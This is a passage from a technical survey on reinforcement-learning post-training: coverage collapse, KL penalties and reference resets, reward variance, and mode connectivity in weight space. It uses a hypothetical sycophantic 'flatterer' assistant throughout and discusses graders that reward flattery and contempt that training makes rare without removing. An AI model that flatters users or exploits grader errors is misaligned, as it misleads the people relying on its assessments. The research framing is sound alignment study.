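By late 2026, the most useful experiments treated reach as a matter of degree. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, 2026) trained small models from scratch on a puzzle in which a key usually opens a chest. Sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool works, so the model should switch tools after two failures. By controlling the pretraining games, the researchers could make switching as rare as they liked, and they calculated its exact probability instead of estimating it from samples.

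A group of attempts can teach the model to switch only if at least one attempt switches and wins. The expected number of such groups, calculated before training, predicted which runs would succeed. A run had a 10% chance of success with 10 expected groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with 80. When the pretraining games showed the right switch in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. Training even made switching rarer, because it kept rewarding the key. With four to eight times the training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch when the pretraining games showed it in 1 of 232 decisions.

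How a developer divides the attempts into groups also matters. With the same total number of attempts, 9 out of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 out of 10 succeeded with groups of 256, because a second success in the same group adds little. With a strong KL penalty, a run needed about 50% more successful groups.

These results support part of each view. The starting model determined how large a budget the behaviour needed, and the actual budget determined whether the model learned it. A run that learned to switch usually did so for all nine rules in the test at once. In one run, the model never tried the right tool for a particular rule during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned a general habit from successes elsewhere. The models had at most 85 million weights and all nine rules had the same structure,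 so the number 35 and such wide generalization may not hold for a large language model.

### From checkable answers to frankness

The flatterer is frank once in a hundred responses, which is not rare by the standards of these experiments. With groups of 16, about 15% of groups would contain a frank response, so about 240 groups would include 35 useful ones. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised success on three sets of robot tasks from about 2% to about 70% within 148 updates. Arguments that training can never reach certain behaviours hardly apply if the wanted behaviour is this common at the start.

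Recognizing the behaviour is harder. Suppose a grader mistakes one flattering response in 1,000 for a frank one. A model that is never frank would then score 64% on pass@1,024. If one response in a million were frank, mistakes would outnumber frank responses among those rewarded by about a thousand to one, and training would mostly reinforce the kinds of flattery the grader misjudges. If one in a hundred were frank, frank responses would outnumber mistakes by ten to one. The rarer a behaviour is, the more accurate its grader has to be, and the programs that check code and mathematics are unusually accurate.

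Staged rewards, which give credit for partial progress, are also harder to design for a manner such as frankness than for coding. A program that passes half its tests is often a step towards one that passes them all, but a half-frank assessment may be no closer to frankness than one that isn't frank at all.

Pass@k is also a weaker standard than alignment requires. A founder who asks once doesn't benefit from a frank answer that would have appeared on the eightieth attempt. For unwanted behaviour, developers need to know the chance of at least one bad response among a very large number. If training reduces contempt from 1% of responses to one in 10,000, developers who test 512 samples will probably find none, but a million users who each ask once will receive about 100 contemptuous replies. Findings that training mostly changes frequencies are worrying because they suggest that it may make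 bad behaviour rare without removing it.

### An experiment that would settle the point

The decisive experiment would create several versions of one model with the same component skills, differing only in how often they show a certain behaviour, from one response in a hundred to one in ten million. Researchers would calculate each version's rate on the training prompts, using the model's own probabilities where possible, because Qu tested other prompts and missed the successes that mattered. Before training, they would publish the expected number of successes for each version and budget.

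They would then train each version many times, rewarding only finished responses. Separate runs would add reference resets, staged rewards or a few human-written examples to show the effect of each. They would draw as many samples from the starting model, with as many tokens per sample, as the training run used. A second set of samples from the starting model would show how many gains and losses arise by chance. Checkers would examine the steps as well as the answers.

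If training outcomes followed the expected number of successes at every level, a rarer behaviour would simply take more attempts to train, and each developer could work out whether it had enough compute. If runs regularly succeeded when the expected number was far below one, training would be building the behaviour from related successes, and how often the starting model showed the behaviour would be a poor guide to what it could learn. If runs failed even with hundreds of expected successes, something other than rarity would be blocking them.

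The same design could then test frankness in a large pretrained model, with people reading a sample of the responses the grader accepted. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues have tried their puzzle on OLMo-3, a pretrained model with 7 billion weights, but the model could not yet play whole games reliably enough for them to train it.

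## Does gradient training find the path when one exists?

The rarity of the best response cannot explain every failure. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, a paper from November 2026, constructs cases in which the starting model already gives the best response once in six attempts. A path of steadily improving policies connects this model to one that gives the best response nearly every time, but gradient training can take billions of updates to get there.

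### How the best response becomes rare

When developers reset the reference model and solve each round exactly, the best response becomes more likely relative to every other response in every round. Ordinary gradient training doesn't guarantee this. Suppose each response has its own adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Without a penalty, as in Yao and colleagues' formula, an update changes a response's score in proportion to its probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average. The score of a common response with a middling reward can therefore rise faster than that of a rarer response with a better reward.

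The paper simulates this with one prompt and 102 possible responses. In the flatterer example, one response is frank and kind, with a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1/16. Another is the stock list of "concerns", with a reward of 0.8 and a starting probability of 1/3. The other hundred are flattering, have a reward of 0 and share the remaining probability. The average reward is about 0.33. With a learning rate of 1, the first update adds 0.157 to the list's score and 0.042 to the frank response's score, and subtracts 0.002 from the score of each flattering response.

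Each flattering response is rare, so its score barely moves. These responses lose probability mainly because the list's score is rising. That rise also lowers the frank response's probability from the first update, even though the frank response has the highest reward and the average reward is increasing.

As the list takes over, the average reward approaches 0.8 and the list stops gaining. The frank response's reward is now 0.2 above average, but training multiplies that advantage by the response's tiny probability. If flattery has almost vanished, doubling the frank response's probability takes about 1,250 updates when it starts at one in a thousand and about 1.25 million when it starts at one in a million. A developer would see the reward climb quickly and then stay flat for a long time. The paper calls this loss of the best response coverage collapse.

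### The theorem

The paper measures coverage as the average number of samples needed to see a best response, so lower is better. For any permitted shortfall ε up to 1/64, it constructs a problem with one prompt and a starting coverage of 6. The best response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1/6. A near-best response has a reward of 1 − 3ε and a starting probability of 1/3, and about 1/ε worthless responses share the remaining probability of 1/2.

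In the paper's setting, training uses exact gradients, so there is no sampling noise. Each response has its own score, so one behaviour cannot interfere with another through shared weights. The KL penalty to the starting model may have any strength, including zero. The paper proves that before the policy can settle within ε of the best reward, it must pass through a point where its coverage is exponentially worse than at the start. The number of updates is also exponential in 1/√ε.

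The proof includes explicit constants, which give the following minimums at the largest learning rate it allows, 0.2.

| Permitted shortfall (ε) | Reward of the near-best response | Samples to see the best response, at the worst point | Updates with a KL penalty | Updates with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 | no useful bound | at least 1 | at least 17 |
| 0.001 | 0.997 | over 380 | at least 680 | at least 4 × 10²⁵ |
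| 0.0001 | 0.9997 | over 10 billion | at least 57 billion | about 10²⁷⁰ |

The first row is harmless in terms of reward. The numbers become enormous only when the two best responses nearly tie, and a model stuck on the near-best response is then only 3ε short of the maximum. The failure matters when a small difference in reward corresponds to a large difference in behaviour. If graders give the list of "concerns" 0.997 and a frank assessment 1, the model could keep giving the list almost indefinitely during training, while its reward appears to have reached the maximum.

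Simple sampling does not have this problem. If a developer draws 26 responses from the starting model and keeps the highest-scoring one, they will get the best response 99% of the time.

The theorem also addresses how long gradient training takes to reach a best policy, which the earlier proof about policies stored as tables left open. The policies in this theorem are also stored as tables, so training has no worse local optimum to get stuck at, but it can still take longer than any developer could wait.

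### Why a penalty to the starting model fails

A policy that always gives the near-best response falls 3ε short of the maximum, so a policy within ε of the maximum can give that response at most a third of the time. The best response starts out half as common as the near-best one and must become at least twice as common, so the odds between them must change at least fourfold. In the exact formula for the best penalized policy, these odds change by a factor of exp(3ε/β). This means β can be at most 3ε / ln 4, or about 0.022 when ε is 0.01. If the penalty is stronger than that, training never settles within ε of the maximum, however long it runs.

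A penalty this weak does little while coverage is collapsing, because its effect grows only with the logarithm of how far the odds have moved. If the odds of the best response against its rival have fallen a thousandfold, the penalty adds 0.022 × 6.9, or about 0.15, to the best response's advantage over that rival. The update then multiplies that advantage by the best response's probability, which is very small by then. The penalty still shortens the stall, as the table suggests, but it becomes strong only after most of the coverage has been lost.

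### What regular resets change

A strong penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, so coverage cannot fall far within one round. Resetting the reference then lets the next round continue from the improved policy. In the simulation with 102 responses, a fixed reference needed a β of about 0.042 to allow a reward of 0.99, and training first reached that reward after 7,364 updates. With a β thirty times larger (1.28) and a reset every 100 updates, training took 2,911 updates. Resetting every 10 updates reduced this to 520. The paper reports no experiments on language models.

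Resetting the reference model after every update would not help, because KL divergence has zero slope at the reference model and the penalty therefore has no effect on the first step away from it. According to the paper, developers commonly take between one and four gradient steps on each batch of responses. If they also reset the reference with every batch, the penalty has little effect.

The central guarantee holds for any kind of policy, provided each round ends close enough to its exact target. After T rounds, the reward is within β × ln(2C) / T of the best possible, where C is the starting coverage. On most prompts, every policy along the way also gives a best response at least half as often as the starting model did. With β at 1 and C at 6, guaranteeing a reward within 0.01 of the best possible takes 249 rounds. To be close enough by the paper's formula, each of those rounds must end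 within about six billionths of a nat of its target. Training may well succeed with much larger errors, but the theorem would no longer guarantee it.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* shows that gradient training can meet such a standard in a simpler model, where training adjusts only a final linear layer on top of frozen features and the reward is a weighted sum of the same features. A version of PPO with resets and no clipping then needs a number of updates that grows as C/ε³, which is far slower than exponential growth. The number of samples also grows in proportion to C, so training still has to search for a one-in-a-million behaviour, even with resets.

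For more general policies, the paper bounds the number of samples that a clipped version of PPO needs, but it assumes that the training procedure solves each round, which is the step that fails in coverage collapse. Whether clipping alone can preserve coverage is still an open question, and it matters because many recipes for training reasoning models now use clipping without a KL penalty.

Some developers already use methods that resemble the remedy. DeepSeek-R1 and ProRL periodically reset the reference model. The Kimi K1.5 and K2 team used a loss that compares the new policy with the current one, so the reference moves without a separate reset. Online versions of DPO, by contrast, can draw fresh responses from the current policy but still measure every change against the original model. According to the paper, these methods are probably prone to the same collapse.

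### A reward that barely separates the likely responses

Training can also stall when likely responses receive nearly equal rewards. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, which measures how much a reward model's scores differ across the responses the policy is likely to give. Accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, measures only whether it ranks pairs of responses correctly.

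Suppose a reward model always correctly ranks frankness above flattery but scores them 0.51 and 0.50. The variance of its rewards is 10,000 times smaller than if it had scored them 1 and 0. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as one over the cube root of the starting variance. In this example, that minimum time is about 22 times longer. The proof covers language models that write token by token, but it assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

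They tested the idea by training Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, with several reward models. A strong existing reward model stood in for people's true preferences. They made a version of it that kept every ranking but moved the scores closer together, reducing the variance from 0.256 to 0.111. Training with this perfectly accurate version raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate models whose variance was between 0.314 and 0.630.

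Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These figures are imprecise because there were few reward models. Accuracy mattered more in longer training, where an inaccurate reward model made the true reward level off sooner and sometimes fall.

GRPO, a common algorithm for reasoning models, restores the size of the update by dividing each reward by the spread of rewards within its group of responses. But this also magnifies grading errors. If 16 flattering responses get different scores only because the grader is slightly inconsistent, training will treat those differences as real.

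Reward variance also depends on the policy, so the same reward model can work well for training one language model and barely work for another. Coverage collapse produces the same flatness during training, because once nearly every response is the list of "concerns", the rewards are nearly all the same.

### Moving the reference in language models

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2025) adds reference updates to DPO, which trains on stored pairs of responses. As DPO separates the better response from the worse one, its loss flattens. In practice, the probabilities of both responses usually fall, and the lost probability goes to responses that nobody judged. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that the flattening makes this drift hard to reverse. Copying the current policy into the reference resets the measured separation to zero and restores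 the loss's curvature.

Tests of the method used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a standard model. With a fixed reference, DPO won 18.2% of comparisons after a correction for length. Resetting the reference periodically raised this to 27.7%, and blending a little of the current policy into the reference at every step raised it to 27.3%. A related method, KTO, improved only from 14.2% to between 14.7% and 16.5%.

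Frequent resets made the results worse. In summarization tests on Pythia-2.8B, DPO with a reset every 64 steps won 30% of comparisons with ordinary DPO and lost 60%, while DPO with a reset every 512 steps won 47% and lost 42%. This pattern fits the theory, which requires each round to come close to its target before the next reset, but the theory is about training on the model's own samples. DPO cannot lose a good response by failing to sample it, so these gains are weak evidence about coverage collapse.

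Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, replaced the KL penalty with corrections. After the policy writes a response, the original model makes the smallest changes needed to fix it. If the corrected version earns a higher reward, the policy also trains on it as a supervised example. The target moves with the policy, although the model making the corrections stays the same.

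For tests on dialogue and coding tasks, Ma and colleagues raised the learning rate until training with a fixed KL penalty began to collapse, then tuned the penalty to restore stability. A model with 3 billion weights levelled off under the fixed penalty and eventually collapsed without one, but its reward kept rising with the refiner. This shows that a fixed penalty can limit training, but not how often it does so at ordinary settings. In a separate comparison on four coding benchmarks, a model with 1.5 billion weights started at an average of 25.2% and reached 29.3% with DAPO, a standard algorithm, and 33.0% with the refiner, which made training take 48% longer.

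Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, found that updating the reference model is not always enough to keep a model improving. When they trained a mathematics model with 7 billion weights, its AIME 2024 score peaked at step 140 and then fell while the training reward kept rising. They returned to the best checkpoint, made it the reference model, and resumed training with KL penalties of different strengths (β). The score still fell eventually with β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, and it stayed stable but stopped improving with β at 1.

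The direction of the KL divergence helps to explain this. Suppose the reference model produces a good type of solution 1% of the time, and training reduces the policy's rate to one in a million. The usual penalty, which weights by the policy's own probabilities, rises by only about 0.01 nats. The divergence weighted by the reference model's probabilities rises by about 0.08 nats, eight times as much. Huang and colleagues measured both versions and found that stronger penalties greatly reduced the policy-weighted divergence but had much less effect on the reference-weighted one. The policy could therefore stay close to the reference model by the usual measure while losing many of the reference model's solutions.

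The remedy adds one correct response from the reference model to every group of training responses and trains on a blend of the two models' probabilities. Average accuracy on three sets of competition problems rose from 40.6% at the best checkpoint to 45.8%. For a newer model with 8 billion weights, it rose from 45.6% to 54.3%. The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts rose by less than two points in both cases, so most of the gain was in reliability. Resetting the reference model periodically gave higher scores than leaving it fixed, but performance eventually collapsed without the added responses.

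These experiments do not refute the theory of resets. In the penalty test, the reference moved only once, whereas under the theory further resets would follow the stagnant run at β = 1. The competition score also fell while the training reward was still rising, which suggests poor generalization. The added responses help only on problems that the reference model can already solve, so they preserve good behaviour but do not find any that is missing.

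### How to recognize a collapse in a large run

The theorem shows that good starting coverage does not guarantee fast training. It does not establish how often large models encounter a near-tie like the one it constructs. Real models share weights among responses, so learning from one frank assessment may make others more likely, as happened with switching tools in Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzle. Shared weights can also let the list of "concerns" displace frank assessments on prompts where the list was never rewarded.

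Razin and colleagues point out that language models rarely give one response almost all the probability, which makes the most extreme stalls less likely. But a model can word its answers in thousands of ways and still give the same kind of answer every time. Chen and colleagues found that average accuracy rose slowly while pass@256 fell. Coverage collapse would produce this pattern, but so could interference between problems through shared weights.

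Developers could distinguish these causes by tracking the best responses during a large run. Before training, they would sample the starting model many times on a few hundred prompts and have people pick the best responses. At each saved checkpoint, they would compute the log probability of those responses and the variance of the reward within groups. They could compute the log probability even for a response that had become too rare to sample. Since a response may become less likely only because the model now words it differently, they would also draw new samples and count how many were as good.

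If the average reward rose while the best responses became much rarer in both measures, coverage would be collapsing. If the best responses stayed common but the variance was tiny, the reward model would be the more likely problem. If neither changed much and scores on new problems still fell, the model would be generalizing badly.

Developers could test the remedy by copying a checkpoint whose coverage is collapsing and continuing to train the copies on equal budgets. One copy would keep its fixed reference, another would use a strong penalty with regular resets, and a third would add correct responses from an earlier checkpoint. If the copy with resets recovered the lost responses in far fewer updates than the copy with a fixed reference, the theory would have passed a test on a real language model. If only the copy with added responses recovered, the lost behaviour had probably become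 too rare to find again by sampling.

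## Are good solutions connected in the space of weights?

The theory of resets describes how a policy should change, but training can only change the weights. Zeng, Doan and Romberg's theorem guarantees a path of good policies through the space of weights only for impractically wide networks. For ordinary networks, researchers have to look for paths by experiment. They take two trained models, choose a route from one set of weights to the other, and measure the loss at points along it. If the loss stays low throughout, they call the two models "mode connected", where a mode is a trained solution with low loss.

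If the flatterer and a frank, kind model were connected in this way, developers could in principle get from one to the other in small steps without the model ever becoming bad at its task. Whether the models along the way would also be civil depends on what the loss measures.

### Measuring a barrier

Take two models with the same architecture and call their lists of weights A and B. The straight path between them consists of blends in which every weight is (1 − t) times its value in A plus t times its value in B, with t running from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which a blend's loss exceeds the matching average of the losses at the two ends:

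barrier = maximum over t of [loss((1 − t)A + tB) − (1 − t) × loss(A) − t × loss(B)].

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) define the loss barrier in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.2, model B has a loss of 0.4, and the model halfway between them has a loss of 0.7. The average of the ends is 0.3, so the barrier is 0.4, or more if the loss is higher elsewhere on the line. If the losses were instead 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in order along the line, the midpoint would show no barrier, because the loss would be rising only as a result of B being a worse model than A.

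Blending weights is different from mixing policies. An equal mixture of a flattering policy and a frank one flatters in half its responses, whereas averaging their weights equally produces a single new network whose responses may resemble neither policy's.

### From curved paths to straight ones

Two papers from 2018 found that separately trained networks can be connected by paths of low loss, although early pictures of the loss had suggested that they sat in isolated valleys. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, 2018) joined image classifiers by simple curves. *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) started from the straight line between two networks, which often crosses a high barrier, and bent it by adjusting points along it until the loss was low throughout.

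One common curve uses a third set of weights, M, to pull the path away from the straight line:

(1 − t)² × A + 2t(1 − t) × M + t² × B.

Halfway along the curve, the model is a quarter A, half M and a quarter B. Training keeps A and B fixed and adjusts M to reduce the average loss over the curve. Later methods find paths for more kinds of network. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, whose method moves a network a few layers at a time, reports a path between two image classifiers on which the training loss stayed below 0.006. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) found low-loss paths for a model that generates images and for one that matches pictures to captions.

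Two models need more in common to be joined by a straight path than by a curved one. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) reports that copies of a network that share the early part of their training can often be joined by a straight line without an error barrier, even if they later see the data in different orders. Alignment training resembles this case because its runs usually start from the same pretrained model.

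Networks trained separately from scratch can have a barrier between them even if they behave identically. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute the absolute value of its input by adding the units' outputs. One unit passes on positive inputs and gives zero otherwise, and the other does the same after reversing the input's sign. A second network with the same units in the opposite order computes the same function. But averaging the two networks' weights gives each unit an input weight of (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the averaged network always outputs zero. The barrier disappears if the units in one network are swapped before averaging.

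Large language models have many more symmetries of this kind, including rotations of their internal coordinates. Theus and colleagues matched these as well and found the first low- and zero-barrier straight paths between separately trained GPT-2 models. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) improved the matching by adjusting both models instead of only one. They got barriers close to zero for language models with 160 million weights, and small barriers for models with billions.

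Swapping units can move the weights a long way without changing the policy (the difference is zero nats). So if a barrier between two models disappears once their units are matched, it did not separate two kinds of behaviour. Barriers that remain after matching are more relevant to alignment, especially those between models that started from the same weights.

### Models that generalize differently

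*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) found such barriers between fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early language model from Google. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the training data and the starting values of a small output layer. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The cat was scared by the dog" follows from "The dog scared the cat", but "The dog was scared by the cat" does not, although it uses nearly the same words.

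The copies did similarly well on ordinary test questions, but some did much better than others on questions designed to catch models that merely look for shared words. Juneja and colleagues took the five best and the five worst copies on this second test and measured the loss along straight lines between them. The best copies were well connected to one another, and so were the worst, but lines between the two groups crossed high barriers, even though the loss was measured only on the ordinary questions. They also tried to remove the barriers by matching neurons, but the method produced no rearrangement.

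Copies that avoided the shared-words mistake tended to make a different one, accepting a second sentence whenever it appeared as a grammatical unit inside the first, so the groups do not divide neatly into good and bad models. Still, a copy's group predicted its behaviour on the trick questions far better than did the flatness of the loss around it, a popular explanation for why some networks generalize well.

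More training did not generally move a model to the other group. On a second task, recognizing questions that mean the same thing, copies near the edge of the shared-words group sometimes drifted towards the better group, while copies near the centre of either group moved further into it. This is some of the best evidence that ordinary training can stay in a worse region when a better one exists. Other seeds had reached the better region from the same pretrained model.

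Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, controlled the difference between models more directly. They added a small box to photographs of ten kinds of object, with the box's position indicating the kind. Networks trained on these pictures learned to use the box's position, while networks trained on the original photographs learned to recognize the object. Lubana and colleagues found no straight path of low loss between the two types of network, even after matching neurons, but easily found curved ones.

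They then tried to break the box-reading habit by fine-tuning on 2,500 photographs without boxes. The results below are for networks originally trained on data with boxes in 60% of the pictures. Plain fine-tuning used a medium learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each step). The other method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, deliberately creates a barrier between the new network and the old one.

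| Test pictures | Plain fine-tuning | Connectivity-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Correct box, wrong object | 83.4% | 8.75% |

The last row shows how often the network gives the answer that the box indicates. Lower is better, and guessing would give about 10%. Plain fine-tuning looks slightly better on pictures without boxes, but the network relies on the boxes again as soon as they return.

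The flatterer could fail in the same way. Suppose its assessment of a business plan depends on how hopeful the founder sounds, and developers fine-tune it on plans written in a neutral tone. It might learn to assess those plans frankly but still praise plans that sound hopeful.

In related experiments, Lubana and colleagues varied the learning rate. With a small or medium rate, the fine-tuned network usually stayed connected to the old one by a straight line and still relied on the boxes. With a large rate, a barrier separated the two networks and the new one ignored the boxes, though large rates can also damage useful features learned earlier. The exception was a network trained only on pictures with boxes. It had never learned to recognize objects, so even small steps had to teach it something new.

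This suggests that small training steps may keep a model in a region where it still uses its old method, even while its score on the new data improves. But connectivity-based fine-tuning also starts from the old network and follows gradients, and it could still reach the better network despite a barrier on the straight line between the two. It adds one term that raises the loss along that line and another that makes the network represent pictures with and without boxes alike. Reaching the better network required an objective that favored a different mechanism, and the researchers had to know which feature they wanted the network to ignore.

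### Barriers in current language models

Two training methods can move a language model's weights very different distances and still reach connected solutions. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, with GRPO and with evolution strategies, which makes random changes to the weights of many copies of a model, scores each copy, and moves the weights towards the changes that scored well. On an arithmetic puzzle, GRPO raised accuracy from 20.5% to 74.5%, and 100 rounds of evolution strategies raised it to 75.1%. But evolution strategies moved the weights 87 times as far as GRPO did, in a direction nearly perpendicular to GRPO's.

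Hoy and colleagues then trained each model on three more tasks and tested three blends on the straight line between the final models. They found no significant barrier in accuracy on the trained tasks, and some blends did better than both final models. This is probably because most of the movement under evolution strategies had no effect on those tasks. The distance from the starting weights roughly doubled, from 87 after the first task to 173 after the fourth, as it would in a random walk with four times as many steps.

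Abilities outside the trained tasks were less well protected. After training on all four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and risen to 78.3% with GRPO. Two models can therefore be connected on the tasks they were trained on and still differ on others.

The choice of loss matters even more in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-4B on the same mathematical solutions with six methods that learn from stored responses. The paper reports a sharp barrier between a model trained with DPO and one trained with RIFT, a version of supervised fine-tuning that weights examples by their rewards. The loss rose from 3.82 to 7.06 to 8.64 along the line between them.

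Under the definition above, these numbers are weak evidence of a barrier. The RIFT model has a loss of 2.25 and the DPO model has a loss of 8.64, so even without a barrier, the loss three-quarters of the way from RIFT to DPO could be as high as 7.04. If the 7.06 was measured there, the barrier at that point is only 0.02. It would be larger if the 7.06 was measured closer to RIFT.

The loss is also a poor measure of how good the DPO model is. It measures how likely a model is to give just the answer right after the question, whereas the DPO model normally writes a long solution first. The DPO model had the highest loss but also the highest accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems, 93.5% against about 88% for RIFT. Measuring the barrier in accuracy on full solutions would be much more informative.

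In the same study, two supervised runs with different seeds moved the weights in almost unrelated directions, yet the loss halfway between their final weights was only 0.004 above the average of their final losses. Neither distance nor direction reliably indicates a barrier.

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can also affect which region training reaches. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW, the standard choice, with a newer optimizer called Muon. They constructed a small two-layer network for which the two optimizers end in separate regions of zero loss, and proved that every path between the regions, straight or curved, passes through higher loss. For very wide two-layer networks, they proved that the solutions permitted by either optimizer form a connected set. The required width grows with the number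 of ways the training data can switch units on and off, and that number is extremely large for realistic data.

Small GPT-2 models behaved more like the wide networks. Loss rose sharply along the straight line between two of them, but Zhang and colleagues found a bent path where it stayed low, even between a model trained with AdamW and one trained with Muon. So the clearest proof that good solutions can be disconnected comes from a network much smaller than any language model in use.

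Very small changes can also determine which region a network reaches. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made two copies of a partly trained network, changed one slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Early in training from scratch, changing a single weight produced a barrier between the finished copies. The same change later in training did not produce a barrier.

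Pretrained models were far more stable, and in fine-tuning a barrier usually appeared only after a much larger disturbance. But stability varied greatly between tasks, and some language models became less stable with more pretraining. So developers can't assume that two fine-tuning runs end in the same region just because they started from the same model.

A barrier describes only the worst point on a line, and other points can be better than the ends. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) studied 50 pairs of very wide image classifiers after matching their neurons. Moving each network a tenth of the way towards its partner raised its test accuracy by an average of 0.18 percentage points, while moving it the same distance in a random direction made no difference. The gain was tiny but consistent, which suggests that training often stops a little short of better networks nearby.

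### What a path in weight space implies for training

A barrier on the straight line to a policy is weak evidence that the policy is unreachable. In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) trained adapters, which are small modules added to a frozen language model, from different random starting values. Performance dropped substantially along the straight line between two adapters, but not significantly along a curve of the kind described above. Together with the results on box-reading networks and GPT-2, this suggests that curved paths often connect good solutions. Ruling out every path takes a proof like the one for AdamW and Muon, which applies only to one small network.

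When a low-loss path exists, developers can divide it into steps small enough to satisfy any trust region, because the model's probabilities change continuously with its weights. A KL penalty to a fixed reference model would still apply to the total divergence from that model, however small the steps. If every model on the path is also acceptable, small steps can in principle reach the good policy at its end.

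A path with low loss can still pass through models that behave badly in ways the loss doesn't measure. Suppose the loss measures only whether an assessment is accurate. The flatterer's developers might find a path to a frank and kind model on which accuracy never falls, but contempt rises from 1% of responses to 20% in the middle. The contempt rate along a path through the weights can exceed the rate at both ends, which cannot happen with a mixture of the two policies.

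Lubana and colleagues saw this kind of change on their curved paths. Loss stayed low on the pictures used to find a path but not on altered pictures, because the networks along the path changed from reading the box to recognizing the object. They therefore propose a stricter standard: a path counts only if loss also stays low on every altered version of the data. For an assistant, that would mean testing prompts from hopeful founders, angry founders and founders who ask for praise, as well as the training prompts.

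Training may also fail to follow an acceptable path even if one exists. Constructing the straight line or the curve requires knowing the endpoint in advance, as does constructing the path in Zeng, Doan and Romberg's proof, but gradient training uses only the local slope.

Even a very low barrier can keep training stuck in a poor solution. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a toy network where the lowest path out of such a solution raises the loss by only about 0.003. Training behaves as if the barrier were far higher, because its random fluctuations rarely push the weights in the right direction. The time to escape grows exponentially with the batch size divided by the learning rate. If that exponential factor is 100 at one learning rate, halving the rate makes it 10,000. A developer who takes smaller steps to be safe could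 therefore trap the model in a worse solution for much longer.

### Scoring behaviour along the path

Some researchers have measured how behaviour, rather than loss, changes along a path between two models. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) followed the straight line from the pretrained version of Llama 2 (7 billion weights) to its chat version and recorded how often harmful requests succeeded. They succeeded much less often at the chat end, and models close to that end were about as safe as the chat model. Because this line runs from an unaligned model to an aligned one, these measurements do not show how models behave between two acceptable models that differ in behaviour.

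*SALSA* (2024) used a reward model to score responses from blends of supervised models with about 7 billion weights. The midpoint of any two models had a higher average reward than either one, while models outside the region between them did worse. This is some evidence that good models are connected, although responses could become more contemptuous without lowering the average reward.

*Rewarded soups* (2023) uses a better standard for models trained on different rewards from the same pretrained start. It counts two models as connected only if every model on the straight line between their weights scores at least as high on each reward as the matching weighted average of their scores. Suppose one model scores 0.9 for frankness and 0.7 for civility, and another scores 0.6 and 0.95. The model halfway between them would have to score at least 0.75 for frankness and 0.825 for civility. *Rewarded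 soups* presents the claim that such models meet this standard as a working hypothesis that depends on good pretraining. The standard covers only the rewards that someone thinks to measure.

A more direct experiment would train several pairs of aligned models from one starting model. The models in each pair would be equally helpful but differ in manner, such as in how they deliver criticism. Researchers would sample 500 responses at each of 25 points on the straight line between the two models' weights, and score each response for frankness, contempt, honesty and willingness to help with dangerous requests. They would catch common faults but often miss those as rare as one response in a thousand. Finding those would require larger samples or prompts designed to provoke them.

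They would then fit two curves between the same models, one keeping only the training loss low and the other keeping both the loss and the measured faults low. If only the second curve avoided contempt, an acceptable path would exist, but the loss alone would not be enough to identify it. If repeated attempts to fit the second curve failed, an obstruction would become more plausible.

Finally, they would train the flattering model towards the frank one in the ordinary way, at several learning rates, and give every saved checkpoint the same tests. If an acceptable curve existed but some checkpoints were contemptuous, the training method would be at fault. Developers could then try to correct it by changing the reward or the step size.

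## Does earlier training leave marks that later steps cannot remove?

Developers who let the flatterer pass through a contemptuous phase would plan to train the contempt away afterwards. That plan works only if later training can undo what the phase did to the model, including its effects in situations the developers never test.

Each update in gradient training depends on the current weights, the data and a few running averages in the optimizer, so earlier training can affect it only through these. That influence may not show up in test scores. Two models can score equally well on a test and still differ on unusual prompts, lie in different low-loss regions, or react differently to the next update. If the same later training then leads them to different outcomes, their training is path dependent.

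### Equal scores, different reactions to the same training

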